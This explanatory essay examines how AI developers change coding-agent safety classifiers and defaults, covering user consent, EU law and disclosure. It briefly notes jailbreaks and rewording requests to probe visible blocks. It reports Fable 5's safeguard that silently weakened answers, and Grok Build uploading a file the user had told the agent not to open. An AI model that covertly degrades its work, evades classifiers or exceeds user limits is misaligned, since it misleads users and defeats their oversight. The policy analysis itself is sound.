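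But better prompts take longer to answer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence prompt, about twice as long as with the conventional one. Anthropic says that developers face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A hundred decisions at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes a day, which few people would tolerate for long.

It makes sense to use the classifier to choose which actions get a good prompt. Five such prompts a day would take less than three minutes, and the user would have more reason to read them. Wu and colleagues built an automatic approver that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and then judges what it did. In tests where the danger was hidden inside a script or build file, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35% for each of the six existing systems tested, including auto mode. The approver could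 also show the user what the command did in the copy. This method works only for changes that the copy can undo, so it can't test the effects of sending an email.

Asking people to set rules in advance did not work well in Yan's study. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they stopped only 40% of unrequested actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules.

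Stating the limits of a particular task seems much more promising. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence on scope to each request and ran all 128 tasks again, none of the three agents attempted anything out of scope. The share of Claude Code's tasks ending in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. However, the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, and a real user may not think of the right limit until the agent has crossed it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a standard that would cover such cases, the user's "effective mandate". This is the scope that a reasonable user would believe they had authorised. An agent unsure of that scope could ask once, at the start, before the user has tired of questions.

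Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for the minority of users who already read every prompt. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which suggests that human approval has some value.

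## Consent to a product that its developer can change

Anthropic chooses the mode in which new Claude Code sessions start, so even a programmer who reads every approval prompt can stop receiving them. Approving individual commands gives the programmer no say in that choice. Such a change calls for product-level consent, which is the user's agreement that the tool may later behave differently.

Product-level consent is vaguer than approval of a command because it covers changes that nobody has designed yet. It can still be meaningful if users know roughly what kinds of change to expect and can leave without losing much. But it doesn't authorise any particular action. For example, someone who accepts automatic updates hasn't agreed to let an agent delete a branch.

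### Four ways to agree

Users can consent by accepting terms of service that allow future changes, leaving a new setting in place, or agreeing to a specific change when asked. An employer can also consent on their behalf. How much each form of consent is worth depends on what the developer wants to change.

| Form of consent | Emergency tightening | Loosening of an action classifier | Change of default |
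|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms in advance | Enough for a short, narrow measure | Weak | Weak, because the developer has time to ask |
| Not opting out | Meaningless if users can't opt out | Weak, because the change is easy to miss | Fair, if users see a notice and can switch back |
| Fresh consent | Often too slow, and pointless for a misuse classifier | Strong | Strong |
| Employer's agreement | Strong for the employer's own systems | Strong for the employer's own systems | Strong for work done for the employer |

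Advance consent is a fairly good basis for tightening an action classifier in an emergency. Most people who rely on the classifier would want Anthropic to close a dangerous gap first and explain later. They are much less likely to want stricter checks that last for months, or a new rule about something unrelated.

Loosening a classifier is harder to cover with consent given in advance. Suppose a programmer stops checking where the agent pushes code because the classifier blocks pushes to the main branch. Anthropic then allows those pushes, as it did at some point after March. The screen looks the same, and the programmer may first learn of the change when unfinished work turns up in the main branch. Loosening is rarely urgent, so the developer can nearly always ask users first. The main exception is undoing a faulty tightening, as OpenAI did in July when it restored its old review prompt.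 Asking users adds little when the change loosens a misuse classifier, because most of the extra risk falls on strangers whom nobody can ask.

An employer's agreement counts for a lot because the employer owns most of what an agent at work might damage, but it counts for less if the agent can also reach an employee's private accounts or a client's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave it to the employer to get employees' consent. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make Team and Enterprise customers responsible for "obtaining any necessary User consents", and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar clause. Both clauses appear next to provisions about administrators' control over accounts and data, so they are poor evidence that any employee has agreed to a classifier that the developer can change.

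### The switch to auto mode by default

Anthropic had plenty of time to ask users for their consent to auto mode. It had tested it for several months before announcing on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.

People who had never set a default received a notice inside the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode. People who had set a different default might see a single prompt asking whether to switch. Pinned defaults, such as those a Team plan's administrator imposes through managed settings, did not change. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through the API or another company's cloud, to give administrators "time to review the change".

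The prompt is a form of fresh consent, but Anthropic offered it only to people who had already made a choice. Some of the rest had presumably never thought about modes. Others had read about auto mode, decided they preferred Manual mode, and done nothing because Manual mode was already the default. Both groups have identical settings files, so Anthropic couldn't tell them apart and treated both as indifferent.

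The switch was still fairly mild. A user can return to Manual mode with a keystroke or set it as the permanent default. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses. For users with very broad permission rules, the new default was stricter than the old one. These are good reasons to think the change did most people no harm, but they don't show that people agreed to it.

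Anthropic could have shown everyone the one-time prompt. Many people would have clicked through it, as they do with permission prompts, but people are more likely to think about a question that appears once and concerns how the tool will work from now on. The prompt would also have protected the people who had deliberately stayed in Manual mode, who were the most likely to read it.

Enterprise customers got much longer than a week. Anthropic planned to switch them "in the coming month", but 76 days after the announcement it was still promising to email their administrators first. The user handbook lists every plan as switched by 12 November, which suggests that the change then went ahead, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this in its announcement or say whether it sent the emails.

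An administrator responsible for thousands of employees needs time to check a change against the organisation's rules. A freelancer with access to a client's live database also needs time, because the risk is similar and there is nobody else to check the change, but had only seven days.

The next extension reached people outside programming. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It put this notice at the top of the August article about Claude Code. People who use the apps for office work had little reason to look there, so the notice did little to obtain their consent unless the apps also displayed a notice.

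### Inheriting rules that don't exist yet

Auto mode's classifier uses four lists: the trusted environment, hard blocks, soft blocks and exceptions to soft blocks. Users can add their own entries in plain English. If a list includes the marker "$defaults", Claude Code inserts Anthropic's built-in entries at that point, and the user receives any changes to them with each release. A list without the marker replaces Anthropic's list.

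Suppose two colleagues each want a soft block on changes to the payroll database. One adds the new rule next to the marker. The other copies the built-in soft blocks into the settings file, adds the payroll rule and leaves out the marker. If Anthropic's next release adds a soft block on deleting cloud backups or drops an old soft block, the change applies only to the first colleague, because the second is still using the copied list.

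A user who keeps the marker has agreed to let Anthropic's judgement replace their own, including on rules they have never seen. A user who leaves it out has agreed to a text that they could read in full. This is better consent at the time, but the text doesn't change when attackers find something new. Anthropic advises users to leave out the marker only if they intend to take "full ownership of the list".

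Full ownership of a list doesn't give a user full control over the classifier's verdicts. The four lists are independent, and an exception overrides a soft block. If the second colleague replaced only the soft blocks, a new built-in exception could cancel a block they had kept. Anthropic also supplies the model and the instructions used to interpret the lists, so the same sentence in a settings file may produce a different verdict next month. A user who wants a boundary that doesn't depend on the classifier can write a deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings, which the program applies before it runs the classifier.

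Some users probably stop receiving updates to a list without meaning to. After auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code may offer to run /auto-mode-setup, which drafts a description of the servers and repositories the user trusts. If the user accepts the draft, Claude Code saves the environment list without the marker and writes out the built-in entries it left unchanged. Claude Code normally keeps the marker in the other lists it adds to. The setup reduces false alarms, as the user wanted, but the user also stops inheriting changes to the environment list.

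This can matter for security. Version 2.1.257 introduced an environment entry that describes how well isolated the machine is, and the classifier blocks requests for the machine's own credentials until that entry includes the identity the task uses. A list saved before that version would lack the entry, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain how the classifier treats such a list.

Users who have written no lists inherit everything without having made a decision about future rules. The marker is therefore a useful model of informed consent at the product level mainly for the few users who have seen it.

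If Anthropic tightened the classifier on its server in an emergency, both colleagues would get the stricter version, whatever they had written in their settings.

### What the terms of service allow

Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to the Team and Enterprise plans and the API. Outside Europe, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow it to modify or withdraw its services "at any time without notice to you". It can also update its software automatically without warning. Anthropic makes firmer promises to consumers in the European Economic Area, including 30 days' notice of some changes.

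OpenAI also has two sets of consumer terms. The *Terms of Use* (2026) promise notice only of changes to the terms, while the *Europe Terms of Use* also promise notice of changes to the service. OpenAI has a separate business agreement for organisations.

| Terms | Notice of a change to the service | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers outside Europe | None promised, though it will try to warn users before ending a service | None needed for changes; urgent situations excuse missing notice when a service ends |
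| Anthropic, European consumers | 30 days "where feasible", if the change materially reduces features, availability or functionality | Preventing abuse, legal requirements, security and operability |
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | None promised, except before ending a service | None needed for changes |
| OpenAI, European consumers | 30 days, if the change materially harms the user | None stated |
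| OpenAI, organisations | An email if an update materially reduces functionality | Can limit or suspend a customer's access without prior notice in a security emergency |

Anthropic and OpenAI could each tighten a classifier overnight for most consumers outside Europe without breaking their terms. In Europe, Anthropic could use its exception for urgent situations. OpenAI's promise to European consumers has no such exception, so an emergency tightening that materially harmed them would seem to need a month's notice. OpenAI reserves the right to restrict individuals whose use could cause harm, but that right is an awkward basis for changing a classifier for everyone.

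The two companies' European terms also differ on loosened safeguards. Anthropic's promise covers lost features, so it wouldn't apply if the company removed a safeguard without removing any features. OpenAI's covers any materially adverse change, which could include a lost safeguard. Anthropic probably didn't have to give 30 days' notice of the August switch, because Manual mode remained available.

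If European consumers cancel after a material change, Anthropic refunds the unused part of a subscription bought on its website. Consumers outside Europe who cancel normally get no refund but keep access until the end of the paid period.

OpenAI's business customers have five business days after the email to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if they do. Five days may be too short to find out how much a stricter reviewer disrupts overnight work. The clause comes from the May 2025 version of the agreement, and the five-day limit was still in place in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' legal documents. The agreement also commits OpenAI to reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow, which restrains the company more than its consumer terms do.

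Anthropic's commercial terms stayed the same from June 2025 until at least 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. A clause it quotes excludes liability for any loss a customer suffers because of a "Service Suspension". Turning off auto mode while leaving Claude Code running might not count as a suspension.

Clauses like these establish a user's legal permission, but they are weak evidence of consent in the ordinary sense. They cover almost any change to almost any feature, and a user can't accept the security fixes while refusing a looser classifier. A separate term for emergency tightening, with a time limit, would give users something specific to agree to.

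### Remote changes on a user's own machine

The sharpest complaint about consent came from an analysis of the leaked source code, which said that Claude Code's remote flags "can change any user's behavior without consent". *What the Claude Code Source Tells Us About Trust* calls that wording "a bit loaded" but makes a more careful version of the same complaint. A classifier makes many of the decisions about what runs, and Anthropic can change the classifier's criteria remotely, but developers who write permission rules in a file on their own machines naturally assume that those rules decide.

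A change to the classifier can't cancel a user's deny rules, or rules that require a prompt, because Claude Code applies those first. Rules that allow commands are less secure against such a change, because auto mode suspends the broadest of them. But Anthropic also writes Claude Code and can update how it enforces the user's restrictions.

The usual reply is that software has long worked this way. Webmail companies change their spam filters without asking, and browsers install security patches by themselves. Antivirus software is the closest comparison. It has wide powers over the user's files, constantly downloads new detection rules and may quarantine a file before anyone approves it. People accept this because they would be slow to install the rules themselves, and because an infected machine is a danger to others.

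The antivirus comparison is a good defence of an emergency tightening. It also covers some loosening, since antivirus companies withdraw rules that flag harmless files. It doesn't cover the August switch, which transferred decisions from a person to a model. The antivirus equivalent would be software that stopped asking users before it deleted files, which is a different kind of change from a daily update.

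Claude Code differs from an ordinary code editor because it chooses new actions as it works, using the user's own permissions, and a classifier determines which of those actions go ahead. Access to files and a shell doesn't by itself set it apart, since a faulty update to an editor could also erase a home directory. While a change to a spam filter affects how a company sorts messages on its own servers, a change to an action classifier can affect whether an agent deletes a database that belongs to the user's employer.

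The user also remains responsible for the result. Under Anthropic's consumer terms outside Europe, users are responsible for all of Claude's actions and should not rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. The terms also cap damages at the last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's service terms require users of its agentic features to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". A user can't judge how much oversight is appropriate without knowing how much the classifier is catching. If the developer loosens the classifier, the user needs to supervise more closely, but won't learn this from having given general permission months earlier.

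However, an agent's access to the user's files strengthens the case for an emergency tightening, because the more damage the agent can do, the more the user stands to gain from a quick fix.

Abstract3D's *In the Hands of the Classifier* (2026) argues that people should own the decisions that classifiers now make for them. The essay imagines a car that refuses to drive to a meeting because it considers the destination unacceptable, and then disables itself when the owner tries to drive manually. This example doesn't describe auto mode well, because the programmer can leave it. It fits a misuse classifier better, but the owner's wish to drive doesn't settle whether the car may enter someone else's house.

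### European rules on modifying a service

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, distinguishes between keeping a service up to standard and changing it. A company must keep a digital service "in conformity", which means that the service matches the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect, including on security. It also has to supply the updates this requires. Article 19 covers changes to a continuing service that go beyond what conformity requires, and allows them on these conditions:

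- The contract permits the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer in a clear and comprehensible way.
- If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company gives reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, say when it will happen, and explain the consumer's right to leave or to keep the old version.

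If the change causes a consumer more than minor harm, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and the service remains in conformity.

Article 19 applies to contracts made since 1 January 2022, so it covers every consumer subscription to Claude Code in the EU. The directive defines consumers as people acting outside their trade or profession, and Anthropic's European consumer terms forbid business use. A European freelancer who does paid work on a Pro plan is therefore breaking the terms and may also fall outside the directive. OpenAI's European terms allow business use, under an addendum that limits OpenAI's liability.

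The August switch would probably pass, because it cost consumers nothing, Anthropic announced it, and anyone could go back to Manual mode. The case is weakest on the requirement for a valid reason, since a general statement that services "will change" hardly gives one.

An emergency tightening is more difficult because Article 19 has no exception for emergencies. If the tightening counts as a modification that does more than minor harm, the company must give reasonable advance notice. It isn't settled whether a day's or an hour's notice could be reasonable during an attack. The company's best argument is that the tightening isn't a modification, because it brings a service with a dangerous gap back up to the required standard of security.

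That argument is convincing for an action classifier that has started to approve thefts of the user's data. It is weaker for a misuse classifier, because Fable 5 works as well for a consumer, and is just as safe to use, after a stranger finds a jailbreak. The July tightening therefore looks more like a modification. Anthropic gave one day's notice, and consumers couldn't keep the old classifier. A consumer who had subscribed mainly for Fable 5's help with debugging might have had a right to leave, though Anthropic could reply that the fallback to Opus 4.8 kept the harm minor. Anthropic couldn't remove that right by listing abuse prevention as an urgent situation in its contract, because the directive doesn't let contracts reduce consumers' rights.

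Lawyers were debating the concept of modification before anyone applied it to AI agents. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), an article in a Portuguese law journal, starts its list of questions with "What is a modification".

The directive treats the loosening of a classifier mainly as a question of conformity. If a looser action classifier left the service less secure than consumers could reasonably expect, they could demand that the company fix the problem. If the service still met that expectation, the company might have to inform consumers clearly of the change, but they might have no right to end the contract, because the change would take nothing away from their use of the service.

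### European rules on security updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for digital products, including software that businesses buy. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Some duties to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, and the requirements for updates apply from 11 December 2027. Products on the market before that date must meet the update requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, which is likely for a program that changes as often as Claude Code.

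The text in Prighter's *Annex I* requires manufacturers to make sure security updates can fix vulnerabilities. Where applicable, the product must install these updates automatically by default, with "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism". Manufacturers must also notify users of available updates and let them postpone installation temporarily. *User Control*, a guide for software makers, adds that the user instructions must explain how to turn off automatic installation.

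According to Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the act's preamble and the European Commission's guidance make exceptions to compulsory automatic installation where users wouldn't reasonably expect it, including in some professional and industrial settings. It's debatable whether programmers expect it from a coding agent, but Claude Code already updates itself and lets users turn this off.

Claude Code probably counts as a product under the act because people install it on their machines. The act also covers remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. A classifier on Anthropic's servers seems to meet both conditions.

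It is less clear that a stricter classifier is a security update. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A gap that lets an attacker steal a user's files through planted instructions fits this definition well. A jailbreak fits less well because the user is the one exploiting the weakness, and the user would also have the right to opt out of the fix. When a developer tightens a classifier to stop an agent from misreading vague requests, there may be no attacker.

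The two laws also create opposite incentives for how a developer describes a tightening. Calling it necessary for security helps the company avoid the conditions in Article 19 of the directive, but could give users the right to opt out or postpone under the act.

A developer might avoid both by making the change on its server, because the act's opt-out applies to updates that a product installs. Users could then refuse a stricter rule that came in a new version of the program, but not the same rule applied through the server. Neither law mentions safety classifiers, so regulators or courts will have to decide whether the method of delivery should determine whether users can refuse.

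## Whether users must be told

Notice under a contract or the European directive goes out before a change and reaches everyone. A user in the middle of a task needs something more immediate, which is to know whether a safeguard has just altered the result. A developer can disclose four separate things about a safeguard:

- that it exists
- that it has just affected this user
- that it has changed
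- how it decides

Hiding a safeguard's existence protects hardly anyone, because people who plan to misuse an AI model already assume that the developer is looking for them. The secrecy instead surprises ordinary users, who can't pick another tool to avoid a limit they have never heard of.

The case for hiding individual blocks is stronger, because an attacker who sees a notice each time can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. But a harmless user whose request the classifier wrongly blocks needs the same notice to rephrase, complain or go elsewhere.

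Announcing a change can help attackers if the announcement describes a gap before the developer has closed it. Once the new classifier is running, attackers will discover the change by trying it. After that, not telling users mostly hurts people who relied on the old behaviour, such as a team whose overnight job has started to fail.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for how a classifier decides, because an attacker who knows the exact threshold knows how far they can go. This argument applies mainly to misuse classifiers. The user of an action classifier usually isn't the attacker, and Anthropic already lets Claude Code users print auto mode's built-in rules.

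### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards was invisible to the users it affected. This safeguard covered the development of frontier (most advanced) language models. Anthropic's examples included AI chip design and systems for training a model across many machines.

Anthropic did disclose that the safeguard existed, in a system card of 319 pages. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text, which warned that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would go on answering, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful. It named three methods:

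- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training a small part of it or a small add-on.

Anthropic says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, so the weakening could go well beyond leaving out a few details.

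The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A few customers may therefore have faced heavy interference. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened responses to roughly 30% or more of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than the average, and at ten times the average the share would be about 3%.

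According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), complaints began within hours. On 10 June Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, users would see a notice every time, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. On 11 June the company rewrote the system card and recorded the change in its changelog. The government's cybersecurity order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, so the hidden version of the safeguard ran for three days at most.

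### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic said it restricted this work partly because it worried about speeding up rival developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the safeguards were also meant to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the lead of the US and its allies in AI chips and the software that runs them. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since its terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude and it had just filed confidentially to go public.

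*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic gives its reasons for hiding the safeguard. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

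The argument for not telling users when a classifier blocks a request is sound but limited. Suppose a rival lab wants help with a training system. If Fable 5 shows a notice at each block, the lab can send twenty versions of the request and keep whichever gets through. To prevent this, Anthropic needs a wide safety margin, which means more false positives. If the lab can't tell which versions got through, a much narrower classifier may be enough.

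A rival lab has ways to detect weakened answers without being told. It can run and time the code that Fable 5 writes, or compare the model's answers with another model's. It also employs people who know what a good answer looks like. Students and small companies are more likely to take a weakened answer at face value, so the secrecy may have fooled the rival labs Anthropic was worried about less than it fooled other users.

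### What silently worse answers do

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, set out the objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert thought the visible cyber and biology filters could be frustrating but were within Anthropic's rights. Lambert objected to the hidden safeguard because it misled users, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert also asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, the design the company adopted that week.

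An undisclosed safeguard most directly harms the user's work. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a training run keeps stalling. If the model openly refuses, the engineer loses a few minutes and can ask a colleague or another model. If it gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis instead, the engineer may lose a week and will probably never suspect the safeguard.

Hidden weakening also makes tests of the model misleading. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a visible safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task, so readers can see a likely reason for the gap. If the safeguards had quietly weakened Fable 5's answers instead, an outside tester would have concluded that the model was worse at coding.

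Distrust spreads to users the safeguard never affects. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and the safeguard weakens another 0.03%. The safeguard then causes only about one in 170 poor answers. A user who suspects sabotage will nearly always be wrong, but has no way to check. Disclosing that the safeguard exists while hiding its effects makes this worse, because all users then know their answers might have been weakened.

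Some critics thought the safeguard was really about competition. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" would help those who call AI safety an excuse for monopoly. Such suspicions are hard to settle when blocks are secret, but if blocks are visible, outsiders can collect examples and judge whether the safeguard stops dangerous work or just competing work.

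### More false positives, but visible ones

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. This follows from its argument, because a visible safeguard needs a wider margin.

Even so, users may be better off with a visible safeguard. If a visible block wastes five minutes and a hidden one wastes an eight-hour day, the visible safeguard would have to misfire more than 96 times as often to waste more of users' time. Both durations are guesses, but hidden errors would have to waste very little time or be very rare to reverse the result.

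The rate of hidden errors is also hard to measure. On its help page for the Fable models, Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and says the reports help it narrow the safeguards. But users can't report errors they don't notice, so the claim of "very few false positives" rested on Anthropic's own testing, without the complaints that would normally correct it.

The visible version doesn't seem to have turned out badly. By September, Anthropic said frontier model development was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It hasn't published those rates or a figure for the hidden version, so whether the switch raised them, and by how much, remains unknown. The category is still narrow, and now includes writing low-level software for certain non-standard chips, which fits the national-security reason given in June.

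### Safeguards that were never hidden

Some reports confused the hidden safeguard with Fable 5's other safeguards. The fallbacks for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through distillation all came with a notice from the first day.

The original system card listed the safeguard against distillation among the visible ones, but WinBuzzer (2026) describes it as the hidden one. Fable 5 itself originally gave the weakened answers, and the switch to another model was the remedy. Quiroz-Gutierrez mistakenly describes the original arrangement as a silent switch to a less capable model.

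The stricter cyber classifier of July blocked more harmless programming, but it did not do so secretly, because users saw a notice each time.

### A silent fix in Grok Build

A developer can also make a change that helps users without telling them. In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as cereblab found that Grok Build was uploading whole code repositories to storage run by xAI (now SpaceXAI). The Hacker News (2026) reports that in one test the model needed about 192 kilobytes, but Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to storage. In another test, the upload included the project's full history and a file the researcher had told the agent not to open.

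Turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the uploads, because it only controlled whether xAI could train on the data. A flag on xAI's server determined whether the data left the user's machine. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, the company's marketing had promised that nothing from the user's codebase would be transmitted.

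The uploads stopped on 13 July. The researcher tested the same version of the program six more times and found no uploads, and the server was now sending a setting that disabled them. Another developer reported the same setting. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) also reports that the uploads appeared to stop without an update. The company published no security advisory or changelog entry. It responded on X, where its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete everything users had uploaded.

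The company was right to use the flag, since it could protect people who would have taken weeks to install an update. Saying so little about it was a mistake, because switching off the uploads didn't undo the ones that had already happened, and by then secrecy protected nothing except perhaps the company's reputation. Anyone whose repository contained passwords or access keys needed to replace them, including any they had deleted but that remained in the project's history. A user who didn't follow the news had no reason to do this.

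Users also couldn't confirm that the problem was over. The Hacker News cites an analysis that found the upload code still present in a later version, 0.2.99, so xAI could have turned uploads back on without an update. The company hadn't confirmed whether the flag covered every account or was permanent. Axios adds that it was unclear whether anyone had looked at the data, or how customers could verify its deletion.

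Within days, xAI published Grok Build's source code. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." This seems to contradict the researcher's test, unless the company meant a different setting from "Improve the model". In the published code, Willison found remnants of the upload system and a function that now always returned an error. This is harder to reverse than a flag because xAI would have to change the program. Outsiders can use the published code to check what the program does, provided that xAI builds the released version from it, but they can't use it to find out what happened to the copies on xAI's servers.

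### Hidden marks in Claude Code

Anthropic had its own dispute about undisclosed code at about the same time. Claude Code includes the date in the text it sends to the model. In certain cases it used a different character for the apostrophe in "Today's" or wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. A person would hardly notice these changes, but Anthropic's servers could read them as a hidden signal.

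The code indicated where a request might be coming from. Schmalbach, a software developer who inspected the program, found that it used the computer's time zone and any custom address the user had set for Claude Code's requests. It did not look up the user's internet address or check for a VPN. The website Noqta reports that the program contained a disguised list of domains linked to Chinese AI labs.

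After outsiders found the marks, the Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed them on X. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* quotes him as saying that they were an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and that the next day's release should remove them. The article dates the experiment to June, but it probably began earlier, because China's warning covered versions from 2.1.91 onwards and Anthropic had released version 2.1.88 by the end of March.

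The National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with China's industry ministry, issued that warning on 8 July. *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports the database's claim that Claude Code could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without consent. The database advised people to uninstall the program or upgrade. The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) gives the last affected version as 2.1.196. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude, had already told employees it would ban the tool.

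"Backdoor" is misleading here. It usually means a hidden way into a system, while the code Schmalbach describes only added information to requests the user was already sending. A time zone is also a very rough guide to location. But the database's complaint that Anthropic had neither asked users nor told them was correct, whatever China's motives for making it.

Anthropic replied that it had never authorised people in China to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). This is a good reason to look for unauthorised users, but it doesn't address the complaint about disclosure. Schmalbach notes that the code was relevant to anyone who sent requests through a custom address, and companies outside China may have ordinary reasons to do that.

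Secrecy served a purpose here, because a reseller who knew about the apostrophe could correct it. But Anthropic needed to hide only the method. It could have told users that Claude Code checks for signs of resale using their time zone and connection settings. Some resellers would have changed those settings in response, but Anthropic lost the method entirely once outsiders took the program apart.

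The removal apparently went unannounced too. Noqta reports that version 2.1.197 dropped the marks and that the changelog didn't mention it. Noqta isn't a strong source, and its dates conflict with Alders's: it dates that version to 2 July, while Alders dates the next version to 1 July.

### What a developer can safely disclose

Most of what users need to know is of little use to an attacker.

| | Tell users | Reasonable to withhold |
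|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | The subjects it covers, the data it uses and what it may do | The method of spotting people who try to evade it |
| That it has affected this user | That it acted, a broad reason and which model answered | The phrase or score that triggered it |
| That it has changed | The date, the subject and whether it is now stricter or looser | Details of a gap until the fix is working |
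| How it decides | Categories, examples and error rates, and the full rules for most action classifiers | The thresholds of misuse classifiers |

A notice for each block is the most disputed of these, because it helps people who probe the classifiers. The best evidence that developers can tolerate this is that Anthropic showed notices for cybersecurity and biology from Fable 5's first day, although a miss in those areas could contribute to an attack or a weapon. Anthropic could reply that it had run such classifiers for longer and had time to make them robust. But having had less time with a classifier is a reason to start with a broad, visible safeguard and narrow it later, as Anthropic did with biology.

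The notice should include a reason code, a short label that both people and programs can read. Fable 5's API refusals include a category, so a customer's software can handle a biology block differently from a cybersecurity one. An attacker learns which classifier was triggered but not which words triggered it. When an agent works overnight, the code may be its owner's only way to learn why a task stopped.

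Silently monitoring users is easier to defend than silently weakening the answers they receive. A developer that watches an account for signs of resale doesn't have to announce each check, as long as users know such checks happen and the answers stay the same. But a user may act on a weakened answer, and only a notice with the answer can prevent the resulting harm. Fable 5's original safeguard was therefore worse than the marks in Claude Code, even though Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed and didn't disclose the marks.

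A public record of changes takes little work to keep and gives attackers very little help. Goldman recalls that developers complained earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes to Claude Code, which they said had made it worse. Anthropic handled the August change to its biology classifier much better, with a help page that gives the date the new version took effect in its own products and lists the cloud platforms still waiting for it. A biologist whose previously blocked question now gets an answer can look up the reason, whereas Grok Build's users had to rely on a stranger who was recording the program's network traffic.

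## Who may order a change and who can refuse it

A changelog can record what a developer changed and when, but it rarely identifies who made the decision or who could have stopped it. Authority over a switch consists of the powers to order a change, carry it out and refuse it. Ordering a change means deciding that it will happen. Carrying it out requires control of the servers, accounts or computers involved. Refusing it means keeping it from taking effect, at least on one's own work. Someone who cancels a subscription in protest leaves the product without refusing the change.

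| | Power to order | Power to carry out | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Any change to its own product | On its own servers and through updates | Can decline a request, but has to fight a government order in court |
| Customer's administrator | Stricter settings for members | Through managed settings | Can refuse a looser mode, but not its withdrawal |
| Cloud company | What its own platform offers | On its own platform | Depends on its contracts |
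| Individual user | Stricter settings for their own sessions | On their own machine | Can leave a mode, but can't keep it on |
| State | Whatever the law allows, with penalties | Only on systems it runs | As a customer, can stop using the product |

### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic has published very little about who inside the company can order an emergency change. In its documentation, Anthropic warns users that it may have turned off auto mode on its servers, but doesn't identify the team that can do this or say whether a second person has to approve it. In its posts about the June suspension of Fable 5, the company says only that "we" suspended access.

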